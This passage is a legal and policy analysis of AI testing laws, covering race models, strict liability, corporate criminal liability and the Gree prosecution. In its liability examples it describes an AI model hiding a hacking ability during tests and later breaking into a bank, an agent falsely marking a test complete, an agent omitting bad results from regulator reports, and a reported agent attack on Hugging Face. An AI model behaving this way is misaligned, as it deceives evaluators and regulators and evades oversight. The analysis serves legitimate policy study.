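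A reward helps only if it speeds up the recipient more than it slows the giver, while a sanction can help even when it slows the punisher as much as the target. Rewarders also stay rare because a safe developer does better by accepting rewards and giving none, which is free-riding again. Even so, rewarders make it easier for ordinary safe developers to replace unsafe ones. Rewards don't cause over-regulation in the model because they leave unsafe developers alone where the risk is low.

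In most of the dilemma region, sanctions worked at least as well as rewards. Han and colleagues therefore recommend rewards while the level of risk is unknown and strong sanctions once it is clearly high. The choice is less clear for frontier models, because developers learn the level of risk through pre-deployment testing. If rewards were for safe behaviour in general, a developer could still refuse to test, and nobody would know how risky its model was. A reward for testing itself, such as faster government review for developers that share their results with the regulator, would suit this case better.

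### Punishing only broken commitments

In *Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development* (2021), Han, Lenaerts and colleagues looked for a sanction that would work without anyone having to estimate the risk. In their model, each developer can offer to commit to safety before the race begins. The commitment binds only if both developers agree, and only a developer that breaks it is sanctioned. A developer that refuses to commit can take risks openly without punishment.

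The model has five strategies. Two kinds of developer refuse to commit, one always safe and the other always unsafe. A third kind commits and then cheats. The remaining two commit and keep their word, but only one of them punishes cheats. Both develop unsafely if the rival won't commit.

With an unsafe speed of 1.5, openly unsafe developers took over where the probability of disaster was low, so the over-regulation disappeared. In the lower part of the dilemma region, developers that kept their word and punished cheats took over. At higher risks, safe developers that made no commitment were the most common. The results were similar when an outside institution imposed the punishment. Halving the institution's sanction reduced over-regulation where there were no commitments but left more unsafe development in the dilemma region.

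Commitments work in the dilemma region because a developer that refuses to commit can't exploit a careful rival, which would stop being careful too. As a policy, this would be alarming because it would let companies skip tests whenever a competitor refused to sign. Han and colleagues report similar levels of safety in a version where the careful developers stay safe regardless, so the result may not depend on the threat to stop being careful.

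Cheats did appear in the model when the sanction was inefficient, which is a reason to doubt the White House Accord, since it carries no sanction. California's law is closer to the model, but developers who commit in the model promise to be safe in every round. A developer in California could promise little in its framework, keep that promise, and still behave like the model's openly unsafe developers.

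The case for leaving those developers alone again assumes that they mostly endanger themselves. If they endanger the public, the developers with the most to hide have a good reason not to sign. A legislature could also change another assumption, that the winner of a race can deploy its product without waiting for approval. Han and colleagues point out that this is usually true in AI, whereas a vaccine maker can't collect its prize until the authorities approve the vaccine. Requiring developers to complete tests before release would make the AI race more like the vaccine race.

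### Whether people respond to the size of the cost

Becker's rule and the race models both assume that developers respond to payoffs, but later work from the same line of research gives some reason to be cautious about that assumption. In the online race experiment, raising the maximum risk from 60% to 90% had no significant effect on how often people played unsafe. To explain this, Fernández Domingos and Han built a model with four strategies: always safe, always unsafe, start safe and then copy the rival, and start unsafe and then copy the rival.

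When players in the model fairly reliably adopted successful strategies, their behaviour depended heavily on the size of the risk. At a maximum risk of 10%, most players were always unsafe. At 60%, most started unsafe and then copied, and at 90%, most started safe and then copied. But the model fitted the real players best when higher earnings only weakly influenced which strategy people adopted, and when people switched strategies at random more often. A larger penalty may therefore change behaviour less than the arithmetic implies.

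A company with a finance department probably calculates more carefully than the volunteers did, so Becker's rule should fit companies better. In the experiment, people who played unsafe in the first round were more likely to do so later, which suggests that early moves matter. If companies behave similarly, a penalty that stops the first company in an industry from skipping a test may also stop some rivals from skipping tests in response. *Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence* (2026) lists the effect of public scandals on developers' incentives as an open question.

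### Weak rules for one part of the supply chain

A heavy penalty can enforce a rule that makes products less safe. Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari (2026), in *The backfiring effect of weak AI safety regulation*, modelled a developer that builds a general-purpose model and a second company that adapts it, for example to summarise medical notes. The developer first decides how much to invest in performance and safety. The second company then makes its own investment, and the two share the revenue. A regulator can set a minimum safety level for the developer's model, for the finished product or for both. The penalty is severe enough that each company either complies or leaves the market.

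An earlier version of the paper, Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari's *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (2025), has a simpler case with safety alone. Revenue equals the safety of the finished product, and each company pays the square of the amount of safety that it adds. If the companies split the revenue equally, the paper's formulas give these results:

| Minimum safety | Developer adds | Second company adds | Final safety | Developer earns | Second company earns |
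|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.1875 | 0.1875 |
| 0.4 for the product | 0 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.04 |
| 0.5 for the model, 1 for the product | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

Without a rule, the product reaches a safety level of 0.5. Setting a minimum of 0.4 for the product reduces its safety, even though the companies already exceed that level. The developer knows that the second company must reach 0.4 by itself if necessary, so it stops investing and leaves all the investment to the second company. With an equal split, any minimum between 0.375 and 0.5 has this effect. A larger fine wouldn't help, because nobody is breaking the rule.

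The third row sets higher minimums for both companies, and both earn more than they did without regulation. Much like the two developers deciding whether to test, each would like the other to invest more in safety but can't rely on a promise. With the rule requiring that investment, each can count on it from the other.

Laufer and colleagues prove that, in their full model, at least one weak rule for the second company will backfire whenever the companies' costs give both of them reason to invest in safety and performance without regulation. They also simulated 49,686 combinations of rules and revenue splits. Rules still backfired when the companies could bargain over the split, but only in a narrow range, and the loss of safety was modest. Rules that benefited both companies were more common.

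Laufer and colleagues present these as possibilities and don't measure the effects of any real law. They compare these possibilities with two American court cases from the 1990s about harmful posts on online services. The courts held Prodigy, which moderated its users' posts, liable for them, but not CompuServe, which didn't moderate. Congress then passed Section 230, partly out of concern that the rulings would discourage moderation. A testing law could similarly discourage testing if it penalised developers for bad results but not for failing to test.

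In the model, a weak rule doesn't backfire when it applies only to the general-purpose developer, the main target of the three state laws and Article 55 of the EU's AI Act. Backfiring would be a greater concern if Congress stopped states from regulating developers but let states set low safety standards for companies that use the models. Competition between developers might reduce the effect, since a company using the models could switch to a developer that had invested more in safety. A weak rule can backfire only by reducing voluntary safety investment, so the danger is greater for the reliability and security that customers pay for than for tests of catastrophic risks, which developers might not run at all without a law.

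## Whether guilt should require proof of fault

A company can try to obey a testing law and still break it through bad luck. Existing laws differ on whether that excuses the company. The EU fines developers only for intentional or negligent breaches, whereas a large developer in California can owe a penalty for failing to file a report, whatever the reason.

Neither penalty involves a criminal conviction. A legislature that made it a crime to skip tests or fail to submit reports would have to be more careful, because a conviction condemns the company as well as costing it money. Lawyers call the mental element of a crime *mens rea*, Latin for "guilty mind". It usually means that the accused intended the act, knew the relevant facts or knowingly took a risk about them, so carelessness is not normally enough.

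### When a statute doesn't mention fault

Legislatures often define an offence without saying what the accused must have known, which leaves the courts to decide. In 1948 a junk dealer named Morissette was hunting on a bombing range in Michigan when he took about three tons of spent bomb casings that had lain rusting for years. He sold them as scrap for $84 and told investigators he had thought they were abandoned, according to PastPaperHero's case summary, *Morissette v. United States, 342 U.S. 246 (1952)*. He was convicted of stealing government property, but the U.S. Supreme Court reversed the conviction in 1952. It held that Congress had not removed the need to prove criminal intent merely by leaving it out of the statute.

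The US Supreme Court has largely confined convictions without proof of fault to "public welfare offences" and regulatory crimes with modest penalties, as Darryl Slabe, a former lawyer and policy adviser in Australia, explains in *Make AI Companies Criminally Liable for Preventable Harm* (2026). Public welfare offences protect health and safety through rules on matters such as impure food.

English courts also presume that guilt requires *mens rea*, or a guilty mind. *Sweet v Parsley* (1969) concerned a woman who had let rooms in a farmhouse to tenants who smoked cannabis there without her knowledge. The House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, quashed her conviction for helping to manage premises used for that purpose. In *Hin Lin Yee and Another v. HKSAR* (2010), the Hong Kong Court of Final Appeal quoted Lord Reid's objection to "convicting on a serious charge persons who are in no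 way blameworthy".

In *Gammon (Hong Kong) Ltd v A-G of Hong Kong* (1984), the Privy Council, a London court that then heard Hong Kong appeals, set aside the presumption that guilt requires proof of fault. The defendants had worked on a building that collapsed, and prosecutors charged them with departing from the plans in a material way. Oxford University Press' *Chapter 4 Interactive key cases* notes that there was no evidence they realised the departure was material. The court held that the prosecution didn't have to prove they realised this.

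According to Lord Scarman, courts presume that guilt requires *mens rea*, especially if an offence is "truly criminal". A statute can displace this presumption only if it does so clearly or by necessary implication and deals with a matter of social concern, such as public safety. Even then, the presumption stands unless liability without fault would help achieve the statute's aim by making people more vigilant.

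The condition about vigilance follows from an earlier Privy Council case, *Lim Chin Aik v The Queen* (1962). The accused must have been able to do something to prevent the breach, such as supervising staff or improving business methods. Otherwise there is no reason to punish him, and a court shouldn't assume that the legislature wanted to find "a luckless victim".

A law on testing frontier models would surely count as public safety legislation. A developer can avoid releasing an untested model by waiting until the tests are finished, but even a vigilant developer's tests may miss a danger. Lord Scarman's reasoning therefore supports liability without fault much more strongly for skipping a test than for missing a danger.

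### Three classes of offence

In 1970 the Canadian city of Sault Ste. Marie hired a company to dispose of its rubbish. The company piled it over freshwater springs, to within twenty feet of a creek, and polluted the water. Successive lower courts acquitted the city, convicted it, quashed the conviction and ordered a new trial. The Supreme Court of Canada, in *R. v. Sault Ste. Marie (City)* (1978), also ordered a new trial, so that the city could try to show it had taken reasonable care. Justice Dickson's judgment divided offences into three classes.

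| Class | What the prosecution must prove | What clears an accused that did the act |
|---|---|---|
| Full fault | The act, and intention, knowledge or recklessness | A reasonable doubt about its state of mind |
| Strict liability with a due-diligence defence | The act | Proof that it took all reasonable care, or reasonably believed facts that would have made the act innocent |
| Absolute liability | The act | Nothing |

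English judges often say "strict liability" when they mean what Canadians call absolute liability. The difference matters for a company that did everything it reasonably could, because a Canadian court would acquit it of a strict-liability offence.

Canadian courts now presume that a public welfare offence allows the due-diligence defence. The legislature can require full fault with a word such as "knowingly", or impose absolute liability by making clear that the act alone is enough to convict. If the statute is unclear, the court considers its subject, the overall regulatory scheme, the size of the penalty and the precision of the wording.

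To prove due diligence, a company must have a proper system for preventing the offence and take reasonable steps to make it work. An AI developer could point to software that blocks a release until someone confirms each test result, but a checklist that engineers routinely ignored would not help.

The defence is controversial because the accused has to prove it. English judges in the 1960s liked the idea of a "half-way house" but thought it conflicted with the rule that the prosecution must prove guilt. Dickson found it ironic that they used a rule meant to protect the accused to justify leaving the accused with no defence at all. Australian courts compromised by requiring the accused to raise some evidence of an honest and reasonable mistake, which the prosecution must then disprove beyond reasonable doubt. If the evidence were evenly balanced, a Canadian court would convict and an Australian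 one would acquit.

Legislators can settle these questions in the text of an AI law, but careless wording can remove a defence they meant to keep. The Hong Kong Court of Final Appeal accepted a general defence of honest and reasonable belief but refused it to a doctor who had sold contaminated children's medicine, because the judges took the statute's two narrower defences for sellers to exclude it. The court also discussed a company that had to "ensure" the maintenance of a window-cleaning platform and couldn't escape liability by hiring a contractor. A developer with a duty to "ensure" that its model undergoes certain tests might likewise be guilty because of an outside tester's mistake.

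A statute can also require fault for one part of an offence but not another. In a case described in the Hong Kong Department of Justice's *Summary of Judicial Decision* (2021), prosecutors had to prove a guilty mind about taking part in a disorderly assembly, but not about its likely effect on people who saw it. An AI law could similarly require proof that a company knowingly released a model, but not that it knew a test was missing.

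### The case for convicting without proof of fault

A regulator can easily see that a report is missing, but it will struggle to find out whether the head of testing forgot the deadline or ignored it, because the evidence is in the company's files and its employees' memories. Dickson thought it reasonable to expect the accused to explain what it had done to avoid a breach, particularly if it was a large and complex corporation. In an earlier Canadian case, a company had undersized lobsters among the more than 60,000 pounds of lobster on its premises. The court accepted that requiring proof of evil intent would turn the law into "a legislative sieve".

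Requiring proof of fault also lowers q, the probability that an offender pays the penalty. Suppose prosecutors can prove a missing test in half of all cases, but can prove that the company knew about it in only half of those. Requiring proof of knowledge then reduces q from 50% to 25%. In the earlier example of two competing developers, the fine needed to make testing each developer's best choice, whatever its rival does, would double from $600 million to $1.2 billion.

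Fault may be even harder to prove when the offence depends on what a model does. Just Security, an online law journal, notes that the unpredictability of generative AI arguably shields developers from laws that require proof of knowledge or wilfulness. Negligence may not always be provable either, according to a 2021 report from the Singapore Academy of Law. The report suggests considering two offences, outlined by a government committee in 2018, that would punish developers or operators of computer programs for creating a risk.

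Another argument for not requiring fault is that the rule can be clear in advance. A developer that must file a report by 1 March knows how to comply and doesn't have to guess what a jury will think of its reasons for being late. This argument depends on how precise the duty is. Under the EU's "state of the art" standard, a developer might not learn what the duty required until trial.

The company also chose a regulated business. Lord Reid gave the examples of a butcher who sells bad meat, a publican who serves a drunk man and a manufacturer whose factory is unsafe. English courts had convicted such people even when reasonable care would not have revealed the problem. Nobody has to train a model with more than 10^26 operations, and a company that does so for profit can reasonably be expected to learn the rules. But this choice is a reason to hold the company to high standards of care, and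 less obviously a reason to punish it when it has met them.

The last argument for punishing without proof of fault is that the penalties are small. Dickson noted that fines for breaking health and safety laws were once $20 or $25, but that polluters in Ontario could be fined thousands of dollars and, for a second offence, imprisoned for up to a year. In a frontier AI law, a fine small enough to seem fair without proof of fault is probably far too small to deter a developer from skipping tests to launch first. A small fine can deter when the company gains little by breaking the rule and the regulator almost always notices. Both are usually true of late reports, so a small daily penalty can work for them without any inquiry into fault.

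### The case against

The main objection to absolute liability is that it punishes people who have done nothing wrong. Supporters sometimes reply that convicting a few blameless defendants is necessary to catch the guilty. The Hong Kong Court of Final Appeal called this "unpalatable", especially when a due-diligence defence can prevent such convictions.

Absolute liability may not make people more careful. Dickson saw no evidence that someone who already takes every reasonable precaution will take more on learning that care is no defence. He also doubted that absolute liability saves courts much time, because they hear evidence of care anyway at sentencing.

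Convicting careful developers can also weaken the incentive to be careful. Suppose a law punishes any developer whose model turns out to have a dangerous ability. Let q be the probability that a developer that skips its tests pays the fine F, and r the probability that a careful developer pays it. Testing then reduces a developer's expected fine by (q − r)F. If F is $1.2 billion, q is 25% and r is 10%, the expected fine is $300 million without testing and $120 million with it, so testing saves $180 million. That is less than the $200 million the developer would gain by skipping tests while its rival tested, so the two developers are back in a prisoner's dilemma.

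A perfect due-diligence defence would reduce r to zero without changing q, making the saving $300 million. In practice, the defence would also let some careless developers escape, so it would help only if r fell by more than q did. Under a law that punishes skipped tests, r is close to zero even without the defence, because a developer that runs the tests has committed no offence.

Slabe adds that convicting a company that was ready to prove it had done everything right would weaken the condemnation a conviction should express. Dickson rejected the suggestion that these convictions carry no stigma and so do little harm, because an innocent defendant still loses time, pays its lawyers and goes through a criminal trial.

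Absolute liability could also discourage useful work. Slabe compares AI with transporting nuclear waste, which serves one purpose, so society loses little by deterring some of it. AI has a much broader range of beneficial uses. This is a good argument against convicting developers for harm they couldn't prevent, but it hardly applies to a duty to file a report, which a company can fulfil without giving up any useful product.

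### When nobody can guarantee how a model will behave

The legal researcher Cecil Abungu thinks strict liability for advanced AI is unfair as long as developers cannot guarantee how a model will behave. He is writing about damages, and thinks a company's liability for them should depend on the steps it took to make its model safe. He compares this to indirect discrimination, where most legal systems let the accused justify a practice before deciding liability.

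Abungu argues that convicting a developer regardless of fault would be too harsh, because harm may result from a lapse by the developer, the company that supplied the computing power, the business that deployed the model or the user, or from no lapse at all. Where nobody acted maliciously, he would hold the company criminally liable unless it proves that it wasn't at fault, much as under Canada's due-diligence defence.

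One reply is that if nobody can make a model safe, the developer shouldn't release it. That is convincing if the developer has seen signs of serious danger. As a general rule it is too strict, since no maker of cars or medicines can guarantee that its product will never hurt anyone.

Critics also reply that every rule is unfair to someone, because if a careful developer doesn't pay for the harm, the victim bears the loss. This is a serious argument for making the developer pay damages, but it doesn't justify a criminal conviction, because a fine goes to the state and leaves the victim no better off.

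A third reply is that if guilt depends on what a developer knew, the developer may prefer not to look for dangers, since a worrying test result could later help the prosecution. Abungu's proposal partly avoids this problem by making the developer prove that it took care, which would be hard to do without test records. The developer would still have reason to skip an optional test that might reveal a danger it couldn't fix.

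Abungu's argument against punishing a developer for what its model does is strong, but it applies only weakly to punishment for what the developer's staff fail to do. A developer may be unable to predict how its model will respond to millions of users, but it can find out whether its staff have run a test or filed a report.

### Dividing the offences by what went wrong

Slabe divides the offences in a similar way. If a company misses a reporting deadline or releases a model without a required audit, he would allow liability regardless of anyone's state of mind. For serious harm, he proposes an offence of failing to prevent it. The prosecution would have to prove that the company's AI system caused or materially contributed to the harm, and the company could then avoid conviction by proving that it took reasonable precautions.

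Slabe calls this a negligence offence with the burden of proof reversed, so it belongs in Dickson's class of strict liability with a due-diligence defence. He points out that the company holds the evidence and that a trial would examine its safeguards in public. But Dickson designed that class for offences that are "not criminal in any real sense". For true crimes, he required the prosecution to prove intention, recklessness or something close to them, and said negligence was not enough.

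Slabe wants a conviction to carry strong condemnation, yet under his proposal a court would have to convict if the evidence about the company's precautions were evenly balanced. The Australian compromise would suit his aim better. The company would have to produce evidence of its precautions, and the prosecution would then have to prove beyond reasonable doubt that those precautions were inadequate. There would be fewer convictions, but each would establish the company's fault more firmly.

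Slabe's examples do not include a developer that skips a required test without causing harm. A skipped test resembles a missing audit, because an investigator can check whether the test took place, but a developer may gain far more from skipping a test than from missing an audit. A modest civil penalty could apply without proof of fault. If the legislature makes the breach a crime, the law could allow a due-diligence defence. Fines in the hundreds of millions should require proof of at least negligence, as the EU's already do.

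### Four difficult cases

The table applies the three classes to four cases. For the missed capability, it assumes that releasing a model with a prohibited ability is an offence.

| Case | Full fault | Due-diligence defence | Absolute liability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test run a week late | Guilty if the company knew or suspected that the test was missing | Guilty unless it had a sound system that failed | Guilty |
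| Capability missed in testing | Not guilty unless the company suspected it | Not guilty if its methods were reasonable | Guilty |
| Honest error about the computing threshold | Not guilty if the error was about facts | Not guilty if the error was also reasonable | Guilty |
| Result withheld for security | Guilty unless the law has an exception | Guilty unless the law has an exception | Guilty unless the law has an exception |

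Suppose a developer must run a biological test before releasing a model, but runs it a week after release and finds nothing dangerous. The good result doesn't undo the breach, and the reason for the delay matters more. If a manager decided not to wait for the test, the company would be guilty even under a law that requires full fault, provided the manager's knowledge counts as the company's.

If a software error had marked the test as complete, the company would have a due-diligence defence only if it had built and checked the software properly. The company would not have that defence if the outside tester had fallen behind, because it could have postponed the release. Developers control their release dates, so even absolute liability would rarely punish a blameless developer in such cases.

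Suppose a developer runs every required test, and the model shows no skill at hacking because it can tell it is being tested. After release, it hacks into a bank. If the law only requires developers to run the tests, the developer has committed no offence under any of the three classes.

Under absolute liability, the developer would be guilty of the offence assumed in the table even if it had used the best methods available. This case is the closest of the four to that of the "luckless victim" in *Lim Chin Aik*. With a due-diligence defence, guilt would depend on whether the developer's methods were reasonable at the time. If researchers had already shown that similar models recognise tests, a careful developer would have compared the model's behaviour in tests with its behaviour in ordinary use.

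Courts may find it hard to ignore what became known only after a break-in. *The Due Diligence Defence*, an article in the *Alberta Law Review*, examines judges' use of hindsight against businesses that must design systems for events nobody has yet seen. A statute could reduce this danger by limiting courts to what a developer knew or should have known on the day of release.

Suppose a company honestly believes, based on its records, that it trained a model with 9.7 × 10^25 operations, just below the American threshold of 10^26. The true total was 1.03 × 10^26, because a faulty counter missed a restarted training run of 6 × 10^24 operations. The company released the model without the tests and reports that the law requires above the threshold.

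In a similar Canadian case, an Ontario court set aside a driver's speeding conviction because he had relied on a faulty speedometer, but the province's Court of Appeal restored it, treating speeding as an absolute-liability offence. The due-diligence defence gives a better result for the AI company. A company that believes it is 3% below the threshold has good reason to check its counter, and more reason than one that believes it is 90% below.

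The result changes if the company counted correctly but wrongly thought the restarted run was legally exempt. The Hong Kong Court of Final Appeal explained that a defendant that knows the facts and merely believes it has met the legal standard is pleading ignorance of the law, which is no defence. A regulator could prevent many such errors by answering developers' questions before training starts.

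Suppose a test shows that a certain prompt makes a model explain how to attack a power grid, and the developer leaves the prompt out of its public report because publishing it would help attackers. Requiring full fault doesn't protect this developer, despite its good motive, because it withheld the result on purpose. A due diligence defense doesn't help either, because the omission wasn't a mistake that more care could have prevented.

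The developer needs an exception in the statute, like the one that lets developers in California remove sensitive details from their published reports. A company that hid the whole result, or refused to show the full version to an official entitled to see it, could not rely on that exception. If a company tried to send the official a confidential copy but the transmission failed, it would have made an ordinary mistake of fact, which a due-diligence defence could excuse.

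## Holding companies and their officers responsible

Because a company has no mind of its own, a court can convict it of a crime that requires knowledge or intention only by finding a guilty person and deciding that the person's guilt counts as the company's. Under US federal law, that person can be any employee who was doing the company's work and acting for its benefit. This rule is called *respondeat superior*, Latin for "let the master answer". English law is narrower. As Slabe explains, the guilty person must be a senior manager acting within the scope of their authority. A 2023 Act had already widened companies' liability for economic crimes by senior managers, according to Taylor Wessing's *The Economic Crime and Corporate Transparency Bill receives Royal Assent* (2023).

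Suppose it is a crime to release a model knowing that it has not had a required biological test. A junior engineer skips the test to meet a launch date and tells nobody. An American company would be guilty even if its own rules forbade this, but an English company probably would not be. The English company therefore faces less legal risk if its senior managers never hear about such problems.

Both rules can deal with most skipped tests and hidden results, because people usually make those decisions. They work less well when an AI system commits the harmful act, because it is neither an employee nor a manager and the law does not recognise it as having a guilty mind. Slabe notes that a person who did what OpenAI's models did to Hugging Face in July 2026 would have committed a series of crimes, yet no offence squarely fits the incident. The same gap could affect testing. If an AI agent running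 a developer's release process marks an unfinished test as complete, there may be no employee who knew the test was unfinished.

### Treating an AI system as an employee

The law professor Mihailis Diamantis expects companies to become increasingly immune from liability as they hand work over to algorithms. Corporate Crime Reporter's *Corporate Crime Escape Hatch* summarises his reasoning that the law derives a company's state of mind from those of its employees, so a company that replaces its employees with algorithms no longer has a guilty state of mind. Liability also requires a harmful act, and *Algorithms Acting Badly* (Diamantis, 2021) points out that the law recognises only people as able to act.

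In *Employed Algorithms*, Diamantis proposes treating an algorithm as a company's employee when the company has substantial control over it and gets substantial benefits from it. Prosecutors could then use the rules that already apply to human employees. To establish the company's state of mind, Diamantis (2019) proposed attributing to it the same intentions and knowledge as a company whose employees had behaved in the same way.

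For example, an AI agent that writes a developer's reports to its regulator might, over a year, omit nine of every ten bad results but none of the good ones. If an employee did this, a court would probably infer that the employee was hiding bad results on purpose. Under Diamantis's proposal, the court could infer the same about the company.

The employer would be harder to identify when the developer has sold the model. The customer gives it instructions and receives most of the benefit, while the developer trained it, limits what it will do and collects a fee. Both might be its employers. A model that anyone can download might have no employer once a stranger is running it.

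Slabe calls the proposal elegant but has three objections:

- It ignores precautions. A company that had done everything possible to contain its AI system would be as guilty as one that had done nothing.
- A court would need a pattern of harmful conduct to infer the company's state of mind, and the pattern may be difficult and expensive to prove.
- Prosecutors would still have to fit the AI system's conduct to the elements of an existing crime. If the offence were defined by harm, they would need to prove only the harm and its connection to the company's system.

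The objection about precautions is really an objection to *respondeat superior*, which already makes careful American companies guilty of their employees' crimes. The need for a pattern is a serious difficulty after a single disaster, but a smaller one when many copies of a model behave alike, as about 700 agents did in the Hugging Face attack. The elements of existing crimes also protect defendants. An offence defined by harm could reach a company whose AI trading system lost clients' money through a mistake that would not be a crime if a human trader had made it.

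*Vicarious Liability for AI* (Diamantis, 2023) lists criteria for rules that make one party liable for what an algorithm does, including good outcomes, a realistic chance of adoption and encouragement of explainable software. Diamantis finds that most of the available liability models fail these criteria.

### An offence of failing to prevent harm

Slabe would hold the company liable for failing to prevent the harm, so a court would not have to attribute the AI system's conduct to the company. He models this offence on section 199 of the UK's *Economic Crime and Corporate Transparency Act 2023*. That section took effect on 1 September 2025, according to Dechert's *The UK's New Failure to Prevent Fraud Offence* (2025).

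Under section 199, a large organisation is guilty if someone associated with it, such as an employee, agent or subsidiary, commits a listed fraud offence intending to benefit the organisation or its clients. An organisation is large if it met two of three conditions in the previous year: turnover above £36 million, assets above £18 million and more than 250 employees. The prosecution does not have to show that any senior manager knew about the fraud.

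| | Section 199 | Slabe's offence |
|---|---|---|
| **Who can be guilty** | A large organisation | A company that developed and deployed the AI system |
| **What must have happened** | An associated person committed a listed fraud | The AI system's conduct caused harm above a threshold |
| **Whose intention matters** | The associated person's | Nobody's |
| **Defence, for the company to prove** | Reasonable prevention procedures, or a good reason to have none | Reasonable precautions and due diligence |

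Section 199 might already cover some lies about testing. Suppose that, to win a contract, a sales manager at a large developer tells a British bank that a model passed a security test it never took. If the lie amounts to a listed fraud offence, the developer is guilty too, unless it had reasonable procedures to stop its staff from defrauding customers.

Slabe doesn't specify how much harm his offence would require. If a legislature borrowed California's definition of a catastrophe, mass casualties or damage above $1 billion, the offence would almost certainly not cover the break-ins that developers disclosed in 2026. For a criminal court to judge the precautions in those cases, as Slabe wants, the threshold would have to be much lower, or the statute would have to count an intrusion as harm in itself. But a threshold set too low would bring ordinary software failures into the criminal courts.

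The prosecution would also have to prove that the company both developed and deployed the system. Deployment includes internal use, so a developer could not avoid the offence by keeping a dangerous model off the market. But a hospital that buys a model and uses it recklessly would not commit this offence, because it did not develop the model.

The company's defence would depend on which precautions count as reasonable. The government must publish guidance on fraud prevention to help British companies work this out under section 199. The Home Office's *Guidance to organisations on the offence of failure to prevent fraud* is advisory, but it gives companies a starting point. AI developers would need something similar, especially while experts disagree about which tests are good enough.

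A conviction under section 199 brings a fine. Slabe hopes an AI offence would carry further penalties, such as an order to withdraw a model or probation during which the company must build a compliance programme under supervision. He expects few convictions and thinks the offence would mainly affect how companies behave beforehand.

### A skipped test, with and without an incident

Suppose a developer skips a required cybersecurity test to launch two weeks early, and its model later shuts down a hospital's network, causing harm above the threshold. The prosecutor has to prove the harm and trace it to the model, but not that anyone decided to skip the test or that the test would have revealed the danger.

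The developer has to justify its precautions, and the missing test will make that difficult. It might still succeed if it had released the model to only a few customers, watched their use closely and blocked similar attacks. Its case would also be stronger if it had skipped only a biological weapons test, because that test would not have covered hacking.

If another developer skips the same test for the same reason but no harm results, Slabe's offence does not apply, even though that developer was just as careless. The offence is therefore a weak incentive to run any particular test. If an untested model has a 2% chance of causing harm above the threshold, and half of such cases end in conviction, the developer has a 1% chance of being fined. The fine would have to exceed $20 billion to outweigh the $200 million that a developer gains by being the only one to skip tests in the earlier two-developer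 example.

A legislature could punish developers for the inadequate safety programme itself, including those lucky enough to have caused no harm. Slabe cites a precedent from US banking, where it is a federal crime for a bank to wilfully fail to maintain an adequate programme against money laundering. That failure was central to TD Bank's guilty plea in 2024. Under a similar law for AI, a developer would be guilty if it deliberately ran no serious testing programme.

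Section 199 could also be a model for an offence covering a single skipped test. The company would be guilty if anyone working for it released a model without a required test, even if no accident followed, unless it proved that it had reasonable procedures to prevent this. The engineer's junior rank would no longer protect the English company in the earlier example, but a company whose engineer had evaded a sound system of checks would still have a defence.

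### When officers answer for their staff

Shareholders bear most of the burden of a corporate fine, while the executive who chose the launch date may keep a bonus. Some American laws therefore also hold the people in charge liable. In *United States v. Dotterweich* (1943), the Supreme Court upheld the conviction of a man whose company had shipped misbranded drugs. In *United States v. Park* (1975), it upheld the conviction of the head of a supermarket chain that had stored food in a rat-infested warehouse. Employees had carried out the acts in both cases. As Slabe explains, such officers can be liable even if they neither performed the act nor knew about it, but they have a defence if they can show that they were powerless to prevent it.

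The chief executive of an AI company would rarely be powerless to prevent the release of an untested model, because he could postpone it. The head of safety might be powerless if she had asked for a delay and her superiors had overruled her. The hardest case is an executive who approved a release because a false internal report showed every test as complete. He could have stopped the release but had no apparent reason to, so a defence of reasonable care might protect him better than one of powerlessness.

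These cases arose under food and drug law, and a legislature would have to decide whether to treat AI executives the same way. It could instead require proof of negligence, as some Australian workplace manslaughter laws do. Those laws expose officers to up to 25 years in prison when negligence causes a death at work. Requiring proof that officers knew of the violation would protect them most. New York's proposed RAISE Act 2.0 would require an officer to certify compliance, which would at least make it easier to identify who was responsible.

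### What it took to convict the Gree executives

The prosecution of two dehumidifier importers shows what it can take to imprison executives for withholding safety information. Under the US Consumer Product Safety Act, a company must report "immediately" to the Consumer Product Safety Commission when it has information that reasonably supports the conclusion that a product has a seriously dangerous defect. The duty also applies to the company's directors, officers and agents.

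Feldman explains in *Statement of Commissioner Peter A Feldman on Guilty Verdicts Against Gree Executives* that a knowing failure to report can lead to civil penalties and a wilful one to criminal penalties. Since 2008 the criminal penalties have covered individuals who knowingly and wilfully authorise, order or perform the violation, according to the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Executives Sentenced Under CPSA for Not Reporting Product Hazards* (2025).

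Charley Loh was chief executive of Gree USA, and Simon Chu was its chief administrative officer. Their companies sold dehumidifiers made by Gree's Chinese parent company, some of which overheated and caught fire. The evidence of what the two men knew was unusually extensive. According to the US Department of Justice's *Government's Objections to Presentence Report and Sentencing Memorandum* (2024), by September 2012 they had circulated the Consumer Product Safety Commission's recall handbook and discussed their own possible criminal liability. They then met representatives of the parent company and agreed to "handle it cold" for six to nine months, and a company PowerPoint presentation recorded what the meeting had meant.

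During those months, a third-party test report confirmed the danger and their own lawyer warned them that they had to report it, but they kept selling the machines. When they reported in March and April 2013, they described the machines as safe. This account comes from the prosecution's memorandum, but a jury convicted both men in November 2023 of failing to report and of conspiring to defraud the commission, while acquitting them of wire fraud.

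In June 2025 the judge sentenced Chu to 38 months in prison and Loh to 40. She fined Chu $5,000 and Loh $12,000, although prosecutors said the two had received more than $6 million in bonuses for their dehumidifier work. Gree USA paid a criminal fine of $500,000, part of a $91 million settlement with three Gree companies that included restitution for victims. The US Department of Justice's *Corporate Executives Sentenced to Federal Prison for Failing to Report Defective Dehumidifiers* links the recalled machines to more than 450 fires. Both men appealed, according to Cooley's *First Ever Sentencing of Corporate Executives for Failure to Report* (2025).

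Prosecutors of an AI executive who hid a dangerous test result would likewise need to show that the executive had a clear duty to report it, knew about it, and deliberately kept silent. AI tests often end with the developer unable to rule out a danger, as Anthropic's did for Claude Opus 4. A duty to report only proven dangers would miss such results, so the Gree standard, which covers information that "reasonably supports" a conclusion of danger, would be better.

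According to a court filing (Gree, 2021), Gree USA's chief executive, chief financial officer and chief administrative officer effectively controlled the company. Proving knowledge could be harder at a large AI developer, where one person may run a test, another may read the result and a third may approve the release.

An offence like Gree's also hardly applies to a developer that skipped the test, because such a developer has no result to withhold. To avoid favouring executives who choose not to test, a legislature would need a separate offence of knowingly authorising a release without a required test.

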